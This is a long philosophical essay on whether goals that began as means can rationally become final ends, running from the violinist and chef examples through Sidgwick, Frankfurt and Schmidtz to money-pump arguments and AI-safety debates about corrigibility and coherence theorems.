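In their second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant. A customer orders a chocolate cake, so this time the cake is only a means. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so tries not to waste any ingredient or damage any tool that a future dish might need. The chef also puts leftover eggs back where the other chefs in the kitchen will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Everyone needs clean plates and counter space. A chef who wanted only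 this cake might take as much of both as possible, but this chef leaves them free for the others and may even wipe down a counter for someone else.

This considerate behaviour resembles what AI researchers call corrigibility, which is roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggested that it might be possible to build an AI that has instrumental goals but no final goal.

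An agent without final goals would seem to have nothing to act for. In both examples, the limits depend on a final goal. The chef saves the eggs because the restaurant will need them. Without the restaurant, the chef would have no more reason to save them than to throw them away.

Perhaps the machine could look after whatever would be useful for a wide range of goals that people might later give it. But then it would have a way to rank outcomes after all. Suppose it thinks that people might give it goals with utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that its own actions don't affect. It would choose the action *a* with the highest value of

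p₁E[U₁ | a] + p₂E[U₂ | a] + …

This is the same as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …. The machine would behave exactly as if its final goal were to be useful to whoever turned up. That may be a much safer goal than making paperclips, but the machine's designers would still have to decide whose goals to include and how much weight to give each.

Parts of an agent can work without considering its final goals. Yudkowsky pointed out that an efficient planner can plan how to lay the next stretch of rails without considering what the titanium is for. This works only while the planner's options are limited. If it could also build a second, independent superintelligence whose only goal was to lay rails, it would have to check how doing so would affect the agent's higher-level goals. Ignoring the purpose of its work therefore becomes less safe as a machine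 becomes more capable.

The limits on an instrumental goal also protect only what serves the same final goal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their chef might be willing to harm taxi drivers in another city, but they hoped the limits would extend further, since very different goals often need the same resources. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine gives a reason to doubt that they would. Like any competent agent, it pursues each instrumental goal without spoiling the others. This protects its probes and rails but doesn't help anyone who wants the titanium for something else.

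A commenter on the proposal doubted that goals divide into instrumental and final ones, and compared them to genes. Some genes that evolved early are now very hard to replace because many later ones depend on them. The early genes are not the purpose of the later ones, although they can look that way. Similarly, a person's earliest values may simply be the ones that most of her later strategies depend on. Another commenter replied that some goals are plainly final, such as eating chocolate or not dying. Someone worried about sugar has an instrumental reason to refuse chocolate but still wants it.

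Even on the first commenter's view, some goals take priority over others, and an agent relies on those goals when its plans conflict. Without such goals, Wentworth and Lorell's machine would need another way to decide who gets the last clean plate.

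## The case for keeping goals that began as means

The violinist could give up music and still have other final goals, so her need for final goals does not by itself justify keeping music as one. Her defenders make two further arguments. The first is that wanting something for its own sake is often useful, even by the standard of her earlier goals. The second is that means and ends are not distinct enough for anyone to sort her goals into the two and discard the ends that began as means.

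### When loving the work improves it

The case for dropping such goals rested on a choice between plan A, worth 10 units of the original utility U, and plan B, worth 8 units of U and 5 units of G, the goal that began as a means. An agent that maximized U + 0.5G picked plan B and got 2 fewer units of U than it would have under plan A.

Suppose now that plan B is to join an orchestra, and that people who love music get more out of it because they practise with more attention, the conductor trusts them with solos, and they make friends among the other players. Plan B is then worth 12 units of U for someone who loves playing, but still 8 for someone who plays only for the benefits.

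| Agent | U from plan A | U from plan B | Choice | U obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about U | 10 | 8 | A | 10 |
| Cares about U + 0.5G | 10 | 12 | B, by 14.5 to 10 | 12 |

The agent with the added goal now does better by the original measure. The argument for dropping G depends on the premise that wanting something affects results only through the choices it leads to, which is false here. The agent that cares only about U can't match that result by joining the orchestra too, because without the love of music it would get 8.

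An agent that understood this would want to become a music lover for the sake of U, but it might not succeed. If it has to join before it knows whether it will come to love playing, and the chance that it will is p, joining is worth 12p + 8(1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is above one half. The violinist already loves playing, so she does not face this gamble.

The best-known case concerns happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that someone whose only final goal is his own pleasure will not get much of it unless he already has "disinterested" desires for particular things other than pleasure. A spectator who doesn't care who wins a match, for example, gets no thrill when one side wins. Sidgwick called this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", and concluded that a rational pleasure-seeker should to some extent avoid aiming at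 pleasure directly. He did not think this made the pursuit of pleasure futile, and he saw no great difficulty in following his advice. Someone who follows it will come to care about things like football or the violin for their own sake, and will have a good hedonistic reason to let that happen.

John Stuart Mill argued in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people can come to want a means to happiness for its own sake. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people come to want it intensely for itself because they associate it with what it buys. He thought the same can happen with virtue, and that those who love virtue for its own sake want it as a part of their happiness. Mill did not regard either change as a mistake in reasoning, but he distinguished between them by their effects, since a love of money often makes people harmful to others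 and a love of virtue makes them a blessing. That test is more sensible than rejecting goals because they began as means, which would condemn both.

In "Hedonism," a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that Mill had contradicted himself. Mill had claimed that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, but then admitted that they desire money and virtue too. Calling money a part of happiness does not resolve the contradiction, because coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. This is a serious problem for Mill's claim that happiness is the only final goal, but not for the violinist, who never made that claim and can accept that she has gained another final goal.

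Sidgwick also found no evidence that all our other impulses grow out of a desire for pleasure by association. As far as anyone can observe, children seem to have both kinds of impulse from the start. And people love some activities the first time they try them. The admissions officers got the violinist to pick up the instrument, but she may simply have liked it, so her love of playing may owe less to them than her critic supposes.

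### Frankfurt on the use of final ends

Orchestras and pleasure are particular cases, and in others a new final goal may not benefit the older ones. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a more general claim in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). People usually start from an end and ask which means would help them reach it, but Frankfurt asked what use it is to have the end.

In the lecture *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argued that a person without final ends has nothing worth doing. Someone who wanted each thing only in order to get another could stay busy, but would have no sense of genuine achievement. Final ends are therefore useful because we want them for their own sake. The benefit comes partly from the activity they call for, whether or not we reach them. A life devoted to doing a great deal of good merely by pressing a button would be less meaningful,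 Frankfurt thought, than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. By that standard the violin is an excellent final end, because there is always more to practise.

Richard Moran doubted Frankfurt's explanation of why a life without final ends would be empty. In *The Reasons of Love*, which develops the same argument, Frankfurt wrote that activity aimed only at further goals is always unfinished and so can never satisfy us. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replied that being a parent or a musician is never finished either, and nobody thinks it pointless for that reason. He also found it hard to imagine the life Frankfurt described, because Frankfurt himself held that useful activity has intrinsic value because it is useful. If so, anyone who does useful things already has something of value in itself, and nobody has only means.

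Moran's other objection matters more here. Frankfurt wanted final ends to hold a life together and free it from ambivalence, but wanting something for its own sake does not guarantee that. People can play tennis for its own sake and still play half-heartedly or lose interest after a few years. An overarching purpose would hold a life together, but Frankfurt would need a separate argument that a good life requires one. Moran doubted that it does, because we admire many people without supposing that a single purpose shaped everything they did. If he is right, Frankfurt's argument supports having some final goals, but it does not require the violinist to make music the centre of her life or explain why she should have this final goal rather than another.

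Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from caring about it to tell which of our desires should count. You may idly want to flick a crumb off the table, but you would not mind if the desire went away. When you care about something, you also want to keep wanting it, and you try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. By contrast, a father may feel a real and sudden urge to kill his son but not identify with it. Frankfurt thought such an urge gave the father no reason to act, not even a weak one.

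On this account, the violinist has reason to practise if she would be sorry to lose her love of playing, while a miser who wishes he could stop hoarding has no such reason to hoard. But a miser who is happy with himself does have such a reason. Frankfurt would have to accept this, since he held that things are important to people only because of what they care about. Defending the violinist without also defending the contented miser therefore requires a different or additional argument.

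### Choosing a goal for a reason

David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argued that final ends can be justified using only the ordinary reasoning from means to ends that instrumentalists accept. He was arguing against instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defined as the doctrine that we can choose means more or less rationally, but that our ends cannot be more or less rational. This doctrine is close to the Humean view of ends.

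Besides final and instrumental ends, Schmidtz recognized "constitutive" ones. If you go for a two-mile run for exercise, the run is not quite a means to exercise, because running is exercise. He also added "maieutic" ends, which most philosophers had overlooked. A maieutic end, named from the Greek for midwifery, is one that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. For example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but has no idea which one. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Her earlier goal of finding a career was a maieutic end.

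Schmidtz argued that the reasons for choosing an end need not be the reasons for pursuing it, so Kate could choose surgery in order to have a career without pursuing it for that reason. Similarly, a scholar might cultivate a love of writing because universities hire people who love to write. He may well go on writing after he retires, when it no longer helps him get a job. Whether people's motives can change in this way is a psychological question, and Allport's example of the musician suggests that they can.

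The difference matters most once the original purpose has gone. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But her teenage goal of settling on a career went away because she achieved it. She is no longer trying to get a career, though she still values having one, just as you value your car when it is safely parked. She now pursues the goals her career has given her, and it would be strange to tell her to drop them because they have served their purpose.

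The violinist took up music to get a university place, not to find something to care about, so her case is not quite the same as Kate's. But Schmidtz also considered ends that people don't choose, and in another of his examples Kate is gripped by the end of learning jazz guitar. He held that such an end is still rational in a sense if acquiring it served an end she had at the time, and in particular if it gave her something to live for. The violinist's love of playing probably meets both conditions.

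Schmidtz thought that particular maieutic ends, such as finding a career or a spouse, serve a general one, which is to find things to live for. People who find them have a stronger will to survive, and survival lets them pursue what they have found. He admitted that this is a circle but denied that it is vicious. The student's earlier circle of lessons, concerts and money was worth nothing because she wanted none of it for itself, whereas people want some of the links in Schmidtz's circle for their own sake. If each round of lessons were worth 1 unit in itself, as well as leading to the next, the student's equation V = 0.729V would become V = 1 + 0.729V, and V would be about 3.7 instead of 0.

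The circle still gives Kate no reason to choose surgery over anything else that would keep her going. Schmidtz offered no formula for that choice, but he thought some ends give a person more to live for than others. Coaching a children's football team may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task only makes her feel helpless. An end should be difficult enough to absorb a person and should suit her talents. If all Kate's friends find her guitar playing intolerable, surgery is probably the better choice. Some ends also reduce a person's capacity to care about anything else. Someone who lives to be high on drugs becomes less able to pursue other goals, and other people can no longer depend on him. A chess grandmaster may think chess supremely important partly because he has lost interest in everything else.

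Schmidtz can therefore treat the musician and the miser differently even if both are content. Playing leads the musician to new pieces and other players, while hoarding gives the miser nothing to do except avoid spending money. But Schmidtz is cautious about judging single-minded people from outside. He mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no home, job or hobbies, lived out of a suitcase, and published around fifteen hundred papers before he died at eighty-three.

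### Keeping a goal only while it pays

The violinist's critic can accept everything Schmidtz and Sidgwick claimed and still advise her to love music only as long as loving it brings her more of what she originally wanted. Would a love held on this condition bring her the same benefits?

Sometimes it would. If she benefits because she concentrates better, she only has to keep her mind off the benefits while she plays. Sidgwick thought that people who aim at their own happiness generally do best through "a sort of alternating rhythm", thinking sometimes of themselves and sometimes of other things. The student could concentrate on her playing all term and ask herself in the holidays whether it was worth the time.

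The condition causes trouble when the benefits depend on other people. Suppose the conductor gives solos only to players who will stay, and the orchestra is worth 12 units of U to the student with solos and 8 without. During some terms she gets a rival offer worth 13 units. A student who maximizes U + 0.5G values the orchestra at 12 + 2.5 = 14.5, so she turns the offer down. She loses 1 unit of U in each of those terms, though she would still leave for an offer worth 15.

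A student whose love is conditional would take the rival offer, worth 13. If the conductor can foresee this, the student never gets the solos, so she chooses plan A, worth 10, in ordinary terms and takes the rival offer when it comes. If it comes in a fraction q of terms, she averages 10 + 3q per term. The devoted student gets 12 every term, so she does better if rival offers come in fewer than two-thirds of terms.

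If the conductor can't tell the two students apart, the conditional student gets 12 in ordinary terms and 13 in the others, and does better than her devoted rival. She can keep this up only until the first time she leaves. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make a commitment believable because they are hard to fake. The critic's advice therefore works best for people who can fake these emotions well or who practise alone.

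Schmidtz thought that some benefits depend on the commitment itself, whatever anyone else believes about it. Suppose Kate's husband dies in a car crash. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, her devotion should end at once, and she should start looking for a replacement. But devotion doesn't end just because it no longer serves that purpose, and Schmidtz thought her marriage had given her so much partly because she had stopped measuring it by what it gave her. Because her devotion was so deep, no one else can take her husband's place, at least for a long time.

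This is convincing about marriage but less so about the violin, because the student could love playing deeply and still be willing to reconsider it in ten years. But even she may not be able to stop loving it when the benefits stop, because, as Frankfurt pointed out, people cannot start or stop loving something just by deciding to. The critic may then have to advise people to think as far ahead before taking up a new love as they would before signing a long contract, which is too late to help the violinist, who already loves playing.

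These reasons to keep playing music still depend on it helping her other goals. If it stopped helping her friendships and her degree, she would have to insist that it counts in its own right. Richard Ngo and others have questioned whether her critic can rank goals by their origin at all.

### Goals, genes and roast pork

Ngo developed the comparison between goals and genes into an account of how people come to value things. Suppose genes were sorted into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism passes on for their own sake. On Ngo's account, no genes are terminal, and those that seem to be are early genes that later ones have come to depend on. In plants, for example, the genes for chlorophyll are so important that they hardly ever change. Treating them as terminal correctly predicts that other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them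 on.

Ngo thinks human goals develop in much the same way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for serving them. Some of those strategies become goals, which need strategies of their own. An observer can describe which goals have power over which others, and which would be easiest to replace, without deciding which are final. Ngo suspects that the distinction between final and instrumental goals mainly describes people who have reshaped their goals to fit it.

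Ngo also thinks that an agent builds its values in the process of gaining resources. On a picture he associates with Bostrom, by contrast, an agent spends a long time accumulating resources and only later uses them for what it values, like the machine that puts off making paperclips for a thousand years. Children start with vague values and, as they grow up, fill them in in ways that turn out to be useful. The results can satisfy the original values while going far beyond them, just as a plant passes on chlorophyll genes by being much more than a bag of chlorophyll. At fifteen, the violinist may have wanted little more than an interesting life, and practising for her application taught her what one could be like.

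In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued against dividing means from ends, which he saw as a continuum. He borrowed a comic story from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep building houses, putting pigs inside and burning the houses down. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if an end's value were independent of the means. We find it absurd because we judge an end partly by what it takes to achieve it. Any end we reach also becomes a means to later ones, as the student's university place did.

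A decision theorist can explain what is wrong with burning down a house to cook dinner without giving up the distinction between means and ends, since the utility function can include the value of both the house and the dinner. Dewey's point that people revise their ends as they learn what pursuing them involves is harder to answer. The violinist could not have known at fifteen how much she would enjoy playing in tune with other people. But his view doesn't justify keeping every habit that has become an end, because he wanted people to keep examining their ends in light of the consequences. He would presumably have asked the violinist what she could do with the ten hours.

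Allport's theory of functional autonomy gives Ngo some support from psychology. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few basic instincts or childhood wishes. He wrote that a tree grows from a seed, but the seed no longer feeds it. One of his examples is a good workman who feels compelled to do a clean job even when nobody will praise him for it, and even when shoddy work would pay better. His standards are hard to explain by their usefulness when keeping them lowers his pay.

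But Allport's account of how means become ends still relies on the distinction between them. The workman once did careful work for his wages and now does it for its own sake, and we need both concepts to describe that change. Allport therefore supports Ngo's history of human goals better than he supports Ngo's claim that the distinction is confused.

In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt raises a more radical doubt, arguing that a human value isn't a separate part of the mind. Friendship, for example, consists partly of habits, such as noticing your friend in the street sooner than you would notice an acquaintance, and of skills that you are used to exercising together. If you have drifted apart, these habits can bring the friendship back, and it is not clear what would remain of it without any of them. A skill can also take on a new purpose without losing the old one, as when someone who uses their voice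 for speaking decides that it is also for singing.

The formula U + wG suggests that the student could set w to zero without changing anything else. If tsvibt is right about people, she can't, because her love of music includes a trained ear, a weekly routine and half her friends, and several of her other values depend on them. The essay leaves open whether a more tidily designed mind could keep its values separate from its skills.

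### Compromise goals

Ngo admits that his account leaves open which goals a person should pursue, and he has no formal answer. Informally, he thinks goals can gain a great deal by trading with one another, and that people should help their goals cooperate, especially by forming new "compromise" goals that capture the most important parts of each.

If the violinist's utility is √v + √f, splitting her twenty free hours evenly between practice and friends gives her about 6.3. Suppose she instead starts a string quartet with her friends, and each hour of it is worth 0.8 of an hour of practice and 0.8 of an hour of friendship. Twenty hours of quartet then give her √16 + √16 = 8. The quartet is better than the even split whenever an hour of it is worth more than half an hour of each.

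But she could work all this out from her two existing goals and play quartets only because doing so serves them, so the critic who saw no need for new goals would see none here. Ngo thinks that creating a goal always makes it final in some sense, just as hiring people always gives them some influence on a company's culture.

A compromise goal is worth having for the same reason as the love of the orchestra, because caring about it changes the results. The quartet example makes this plausible. If all four players stayed only as long as the quartet beat their alternatives, they would spend many rehearsals checking whether it still did. A quartet whose members care about it will survive a bad month and learn pieces that take a year. Where caring makes no difference, the critic is right that a good plan is enough.

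### Spinach, dull jobs and selfish genes

One objection to Ngo is that means and ends are easy to tell apart. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, while someone who likes spinach doesn't need that belief. A goal that depends on a belief is mistaken if the belief is false, but liking spinach can't be mistaken in this way. For harder cases, which may need a more careful test, Gloor (2015) suggests in *Means and Ends* imagining a rare species of rodent whose disappearance would have no consequences. If you would still mind losing it, you value biodiversity for more than its uses.

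These tests show that the distinction is real, but they sort a person's goals as they are today, while Ngo's account is about how goals develop. A liking for spinach may have begun as a health regime. The objection also creates a problem for the violinist's critic, because her love of playing passes every test. It doesn't depend on a false belief about admissions, so he can't call it a mistaken means.

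Dull jobs raise a better objection. If useful strategies generally hardened into values, it would be surprising that so many people never grow to love their work. Ngo can answer that hardening comes in degrees, and that someone who hates her job may still have come to care about doing the accounts properly. But the weaker his notion of hardening, the less his account predicts. Neither he nor Allport has a precise rule for which means will become ends, and anyone who takes a job hoping to learn to love it needs to know p.

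Another critic thinks Ngo is wrong about the biology in claiming that there are no terminal genes. On the view Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene*, natural selection favours genes that are good at being copied, and an organism is a temporary coalition of genes. Usually they all benefit from the organism's success, but occasionally one spreads at the expense of the rest, as in a gene drive, where a gene is passed to more than its fair share of offspring. So if evolution has anything like final goals, every gene has one, which is its own survival.

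This weakens the comparison as an argument against final goals. It suggests instead that each of a person's goals is final in its own terms and is usually well served by cooperation with the others. Ngo's advice to look for good trades would still hold, and a person would keep the goal of playing the violin. The goals to worry about are those that behave like gene drives, such as the miser's thrift.

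Describing how values grow is also different from recommending that they grow that way. The founders who would press a button to keep their charity true to its purpose can agree with Ngo about what usually happens to charities. Whether his account helps defend the violinist's choice depends on how definite her goals were at fifteen. If she had wanted only to cure malaria, ten hours a week of music would be drift. If she wanted an interesting life and didn't yet know what that meant, she had much less to drift away from.

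### Managed and unmanaged goals

One reply to Ngo agrees that the old distinction is too rigid and suggests replacing it with one between managed and unmanaged subagents. A subagent is a part of a mind with a narrower goal, which the mind may set up when it wants something it can't get directly. If you set out to get coffee because you want caffeine, but the machine is broken, you will probably have tea. You would not want the coffee-seeking part of you to keep pursuing coffee and take you to a café across town. To prevent that, the mind manages this part by keeping it to a limited task, hiding some options from it, and changing or stopping it at will. An unmanaged subagent has no such restrictions. On this view, most goals lie somewhere between the two, though they tend to cluster near one end or the other.

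A mind that manages a subagent to keep it away from a few bad options has to rule out many more good ones, just as a manager who checks every email gets slow and timid work. Alternatively, the mind can let a subagent act freely, without watching it, if the subagent's own goals include honesty, cooperation and a willingness to accept correction.

The evidence for this account is one person's observation of minds and teams, and its talk of parts that manage one another is a metaphor. It also doesn't quite remove final goals, because something has to direct the managing. But it separates whether a goal serves another goal from whether anything keeps it within limits, which the old distinction between instrumental and final goals treats as one question. The miser's thrift once served his other goals and now overrides them. At fifteen, the student managed her violin practice strictly because it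 had to fit around her exams. Now she plays because she loves it, and no exam forces her to stop. If she still puts the violin down when a friend needs her, she can trust her love of playing without justifying it by what it brings. Her critic, who could previously point only to why she started, has a much stronger case if playing has made her miss three birthdays and a biology exam.

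## The case for one consistent ranking, and what it proves

The violinist's critic could instead ask only that she weigh her goals consistently, whatever they are. Many decision theorists think rationality requires this coherence in the strong sense. An agent may have any final goals, but its ranking of outcomes must fit a single utility function. The case rests on a theorem about preferences and on stories in which people with inconsistent preferences pay for something they could have had for free.

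### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent has a utility function if its preferences meet a few simple conditions, or axioms. Modern versions usually list four axioms, which apply to preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of an orchestra job and a 40% chance of unemployment.

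Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds can make up for them. Suppose the student prefers playing in an orchestra to teaching, and teaching to being unemployed. Then there must be some gamble between the orchestra and unemployment that she prefers to teaching, perhaps one with a 99% chance of the orchestra. She must also prefer teaching to some gamble with worse odds.

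Independence demands that she ignore whatever two prospects have in common. If she prefers the orchestra to teaching, she must also prefer a coin toss between the orchestra and unemployment to a coin toss between teaching and unemployment. (Some theorists who think of an agent as several bargaining goals reject this axiom.)

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that, for any prospects X and Y with finitely many outcomes,

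X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o)

Here X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X.

An example shows roughly why this works. We can give the orchestra a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. Completeness and continuity guarantee that the student is indifferent between teaching for certain and some gamble between the orchestra and unemployment. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the orchestra, teaching gets a utility of 0.7. Suppose she is then offered a coin toss between the orchestra and teaching. By independence, she can replace teaching with the gamble she likes equally well, so the coin toss is as good to her as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% chance of the orchestra, with unemployment otherwise. Every prospect involving the three outcomes can be converted into a chance of the orchestra in this way,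 and transitivity makes the comparisons consistent.

The number 0.7 represents which gambles she would accept, not how much she would enjoy teaching as a percentage of how much she would enjoy playing. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent who violates the axioms will be harmed, so anyone who thinks the axioms are requirements of rationality needs a further argument.

### Sixty dollars for nothing

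The usual further argument is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 example of cyclic preferences, in which a dean offers an academic a choice of three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the prestige.

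She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

An academic who foresaw these trades would not make them all. She would realize that if she held the associate contract, she would pay to swap it for the full professorship. Making the second trade would therefore leave her a full professor and $60 poorer, which she likes less than being an assistant professor and $20 poorer. So she stops after one trade, having paid $20 for a job she prefers.

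But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed how to exploit someone who looks ahead. In a version of their pump, the dean announces that the academic can sign for the full professorship now for a $20 fee. If she declines, he will offer her the associate post for free. If she declines that too, she can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship, both free.

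She reasons backwards from the last choice, where she would choose the assistant post. So when he offers the associate post, she would take it. Declining the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 and be a full professor. She pays, although she could have had the same contract for free by waiting. Earlier pumps of this kind relied on guesses about how the agent would reason after making a mistake. This one doesn't, because an agent who looks ahead would accept the offer at each stage.

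She can still escape if she decides at the outset to hold out for the free professorship and sticks to her plan, even though she will later want the assistant post. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argued that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. To be resolute, the academic must choose a contract she likes less than another available one. Most people would find it easier to conclude that something is wrong with her preferences.

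### Trading down between two careers

Incomplete preferences, such as the violinist's between the orchestra and medicine, are a harder case. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) concluded in *Small amendment arguments* that examples like hers need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, but a money pump seems to show otherwise.

A is the orchestra job, A-minus is the same job at £100 a year less, and B is the medical career. The student prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. She has an offer of A. Someone proposes to swap it for B, and she has no objection. He then proposes to swap B for A-minus, and again she has no objection. She ends up in the orchestra with £100 a year less than if she had kept A.

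Unlike the academic, she was under no pressure to trade. She could have kept A or stopped at B, and the other party would then have gained at most a swap of one career for another. Still, a rational agent presumably shouldn't be open to throwing away £100 a year.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, pointed out that she can protect herself with a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, she refuses A-minus. She can end up with A or B, but never with the pay cut, and she still has no preference between the careers.

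For about fifteen years, people working on AI safety had repeatedly written that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other strategy it could have followed. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy the axioms have a utility function, but not that agents who violate them will lose out. Proving that would require a money pump against every kind of violation, and the student's policy blocks the pump against incompleteness.

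The policy has drawbacks. The student has to remember what she has turned down, and her choices depend on her history as well as her options. A roommate with the same preferences and the same two offers, B and A-minus, would be allowed to take A-minus if she had never had the chance of A, but the student would not. The policy also needs an exception for bad luck. Suppose the student gives up A to apply to medical school and is rejected, and the orchestra then offers her A-minus. Taken literally, the policy would require her to refuse it and stay unemployed, even though unemployment is worse than A-minus.

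### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson thinks the policy rests on the sunk-cost fallacy. By the time the student chooses between B and A-minus, A is gone, and he holds that only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. It follows that taking A-minus at that point isn't irrational. But giving up A and ending with A-minus is clearly irrational as a whole. He argues that if the whole sequence is irrational, some choice within it must be too, and that leaves only the first swap.

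He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent goes on to do later. So the first swap was irrational even if she would have stopped at B. A rational agent with incomplete preferences would therefore refuse to give up a sure thing if the swap could leave her with a worse version of it and couldn't lead to anything she prefers.

Caution protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson built another pump that exploits it. Here it is in terms of the two careers.

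| Step | She can take | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestra, £100 less | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | Orchestra, £200 less | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | Medicine, full pay | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | Orchestra, full pay | take medicine, £100 less |

At step 4 she has no preference, so she might take the worse-paid medical job. To avoid that risk, she would take medicine at full pay at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between medicine at full pay and the orchestra at £200 less. She has no preference there either, so she might take the £200 cut. To avoid that risk, she accepts a certain loss of £100 a year at step 1, for a job she could have had at full pay by waiting until step 4.

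Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. If she reached step 4, she would already have turned down medicine at full pay, so she wouldn't accept it at £100 less. She would take the orchestra at full pay instead. At step 2 she would refuse the £200 cut because she had already refused a smaller one. She therefore has no loss to guard against, so she declines the first offer and ends up in one of the two careers without losing any pay.

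The dispute is therefore about whether the student may take account of what she has turned down. The objection that doing so honours sunk costs is weaker here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive gives up an evening she would have enjoyed more. But the student uses her history only to choose between options when she prefers neither, so she doesn't give up anything she would rather have.

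Gustafsson argues, however, that if rationality merely allows her to follow the policy, breaking it at the last step would not be irrational, and his argument still goes through. To block the argument, rationality would have to require her to follow the policy, and he doesn't see how it could. He may well be right about rationality. But Thornley was asking what an artificial agent would do, and an agent that reliably follows the policy will keep its money whether or not rationality requires following it.

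A possible compromise is to treat money-pump arguments as conditional advice. An agent that wants to make each decision separately, without plans or records, should have complete preferences, but one that is willing to keep records doesn't need them.

### Does the policy make her complete anyway?

Some of Thornley's critics think that an agent following the policy has become complete in all but name. Suppose two utility functions describe what the student cares about:

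| | A | A-minus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Second function | 10 | 9 | 12 |

She prefers A to A-minus because both functions rank it higher, and has no preference between B and either of them because the functions disagree. If she picked one function by tossing a coin and followed it through both swaps, she would finish with A or B. She could reach A-minus only by using the second function for the first swap and the first function for the second. So in this example, avoiding the loss makes her act as if she had one utility function throughout, even though nobody could have predicted which one.

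A defender of incompleteness can accept this and reply that it constrains her very little. The next time she faces an unrelated choice between music and medicine, she can toss the coin again. An observer who knew all her preferences still couldn't predict her career, and a £100 raise still wouldn't decide it. But if all her choices belong to one long sequence and she never forgets an offer, her past refusals will settle more and more of her later choices, and late in life she might look much like an expected utility maximizer.

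### Why an agent might put up with being exploitable

Even if every money pump described so far succeeds, an agent could avoid them all and still not maximize expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work roughly as well as people can. He grants that there may be money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and suspects that the one for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI behaves. But nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, admits that his own argument for continuity is only almost a money pump.

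Suppose the violinist will not accept any risk of deafness for the sake of money. She would pay a pound to avoid a 10% risk, and she would also pay a pound to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but each pound buys her some safety, so she never suffers a sure loss. Her preferences violate continuity, and no ordinary utility function can represent them.

Bales also doubted that a capable agent would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. To run one, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, have the goods to trade and want to cheat it. Most real exploitation works by fraud, force or superior knowledge, and a utility function doesn't protect against those. No computer can calculate expected utility in very fine detail either, so an agent may do better to put its effort into learning about the stock market than into making its preferences consistent.

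A company board that votes by majority can have circular preferences like the academic's. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely and still vote by majority, so Bales inferred that either circular preferences do little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

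An agent with circular preferences may have a reason not to correct them. The academic could appoint a negotiator who shares her preferences, except that he prefers the full professorship to the assistant one. His ranking is consistent, so no dean can pump him for money. But he will pay $20 to exchange an assistant professorship for a full one, which leaves her worse off by her own preferences.

Bales concluded that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face, but probably not all the way.

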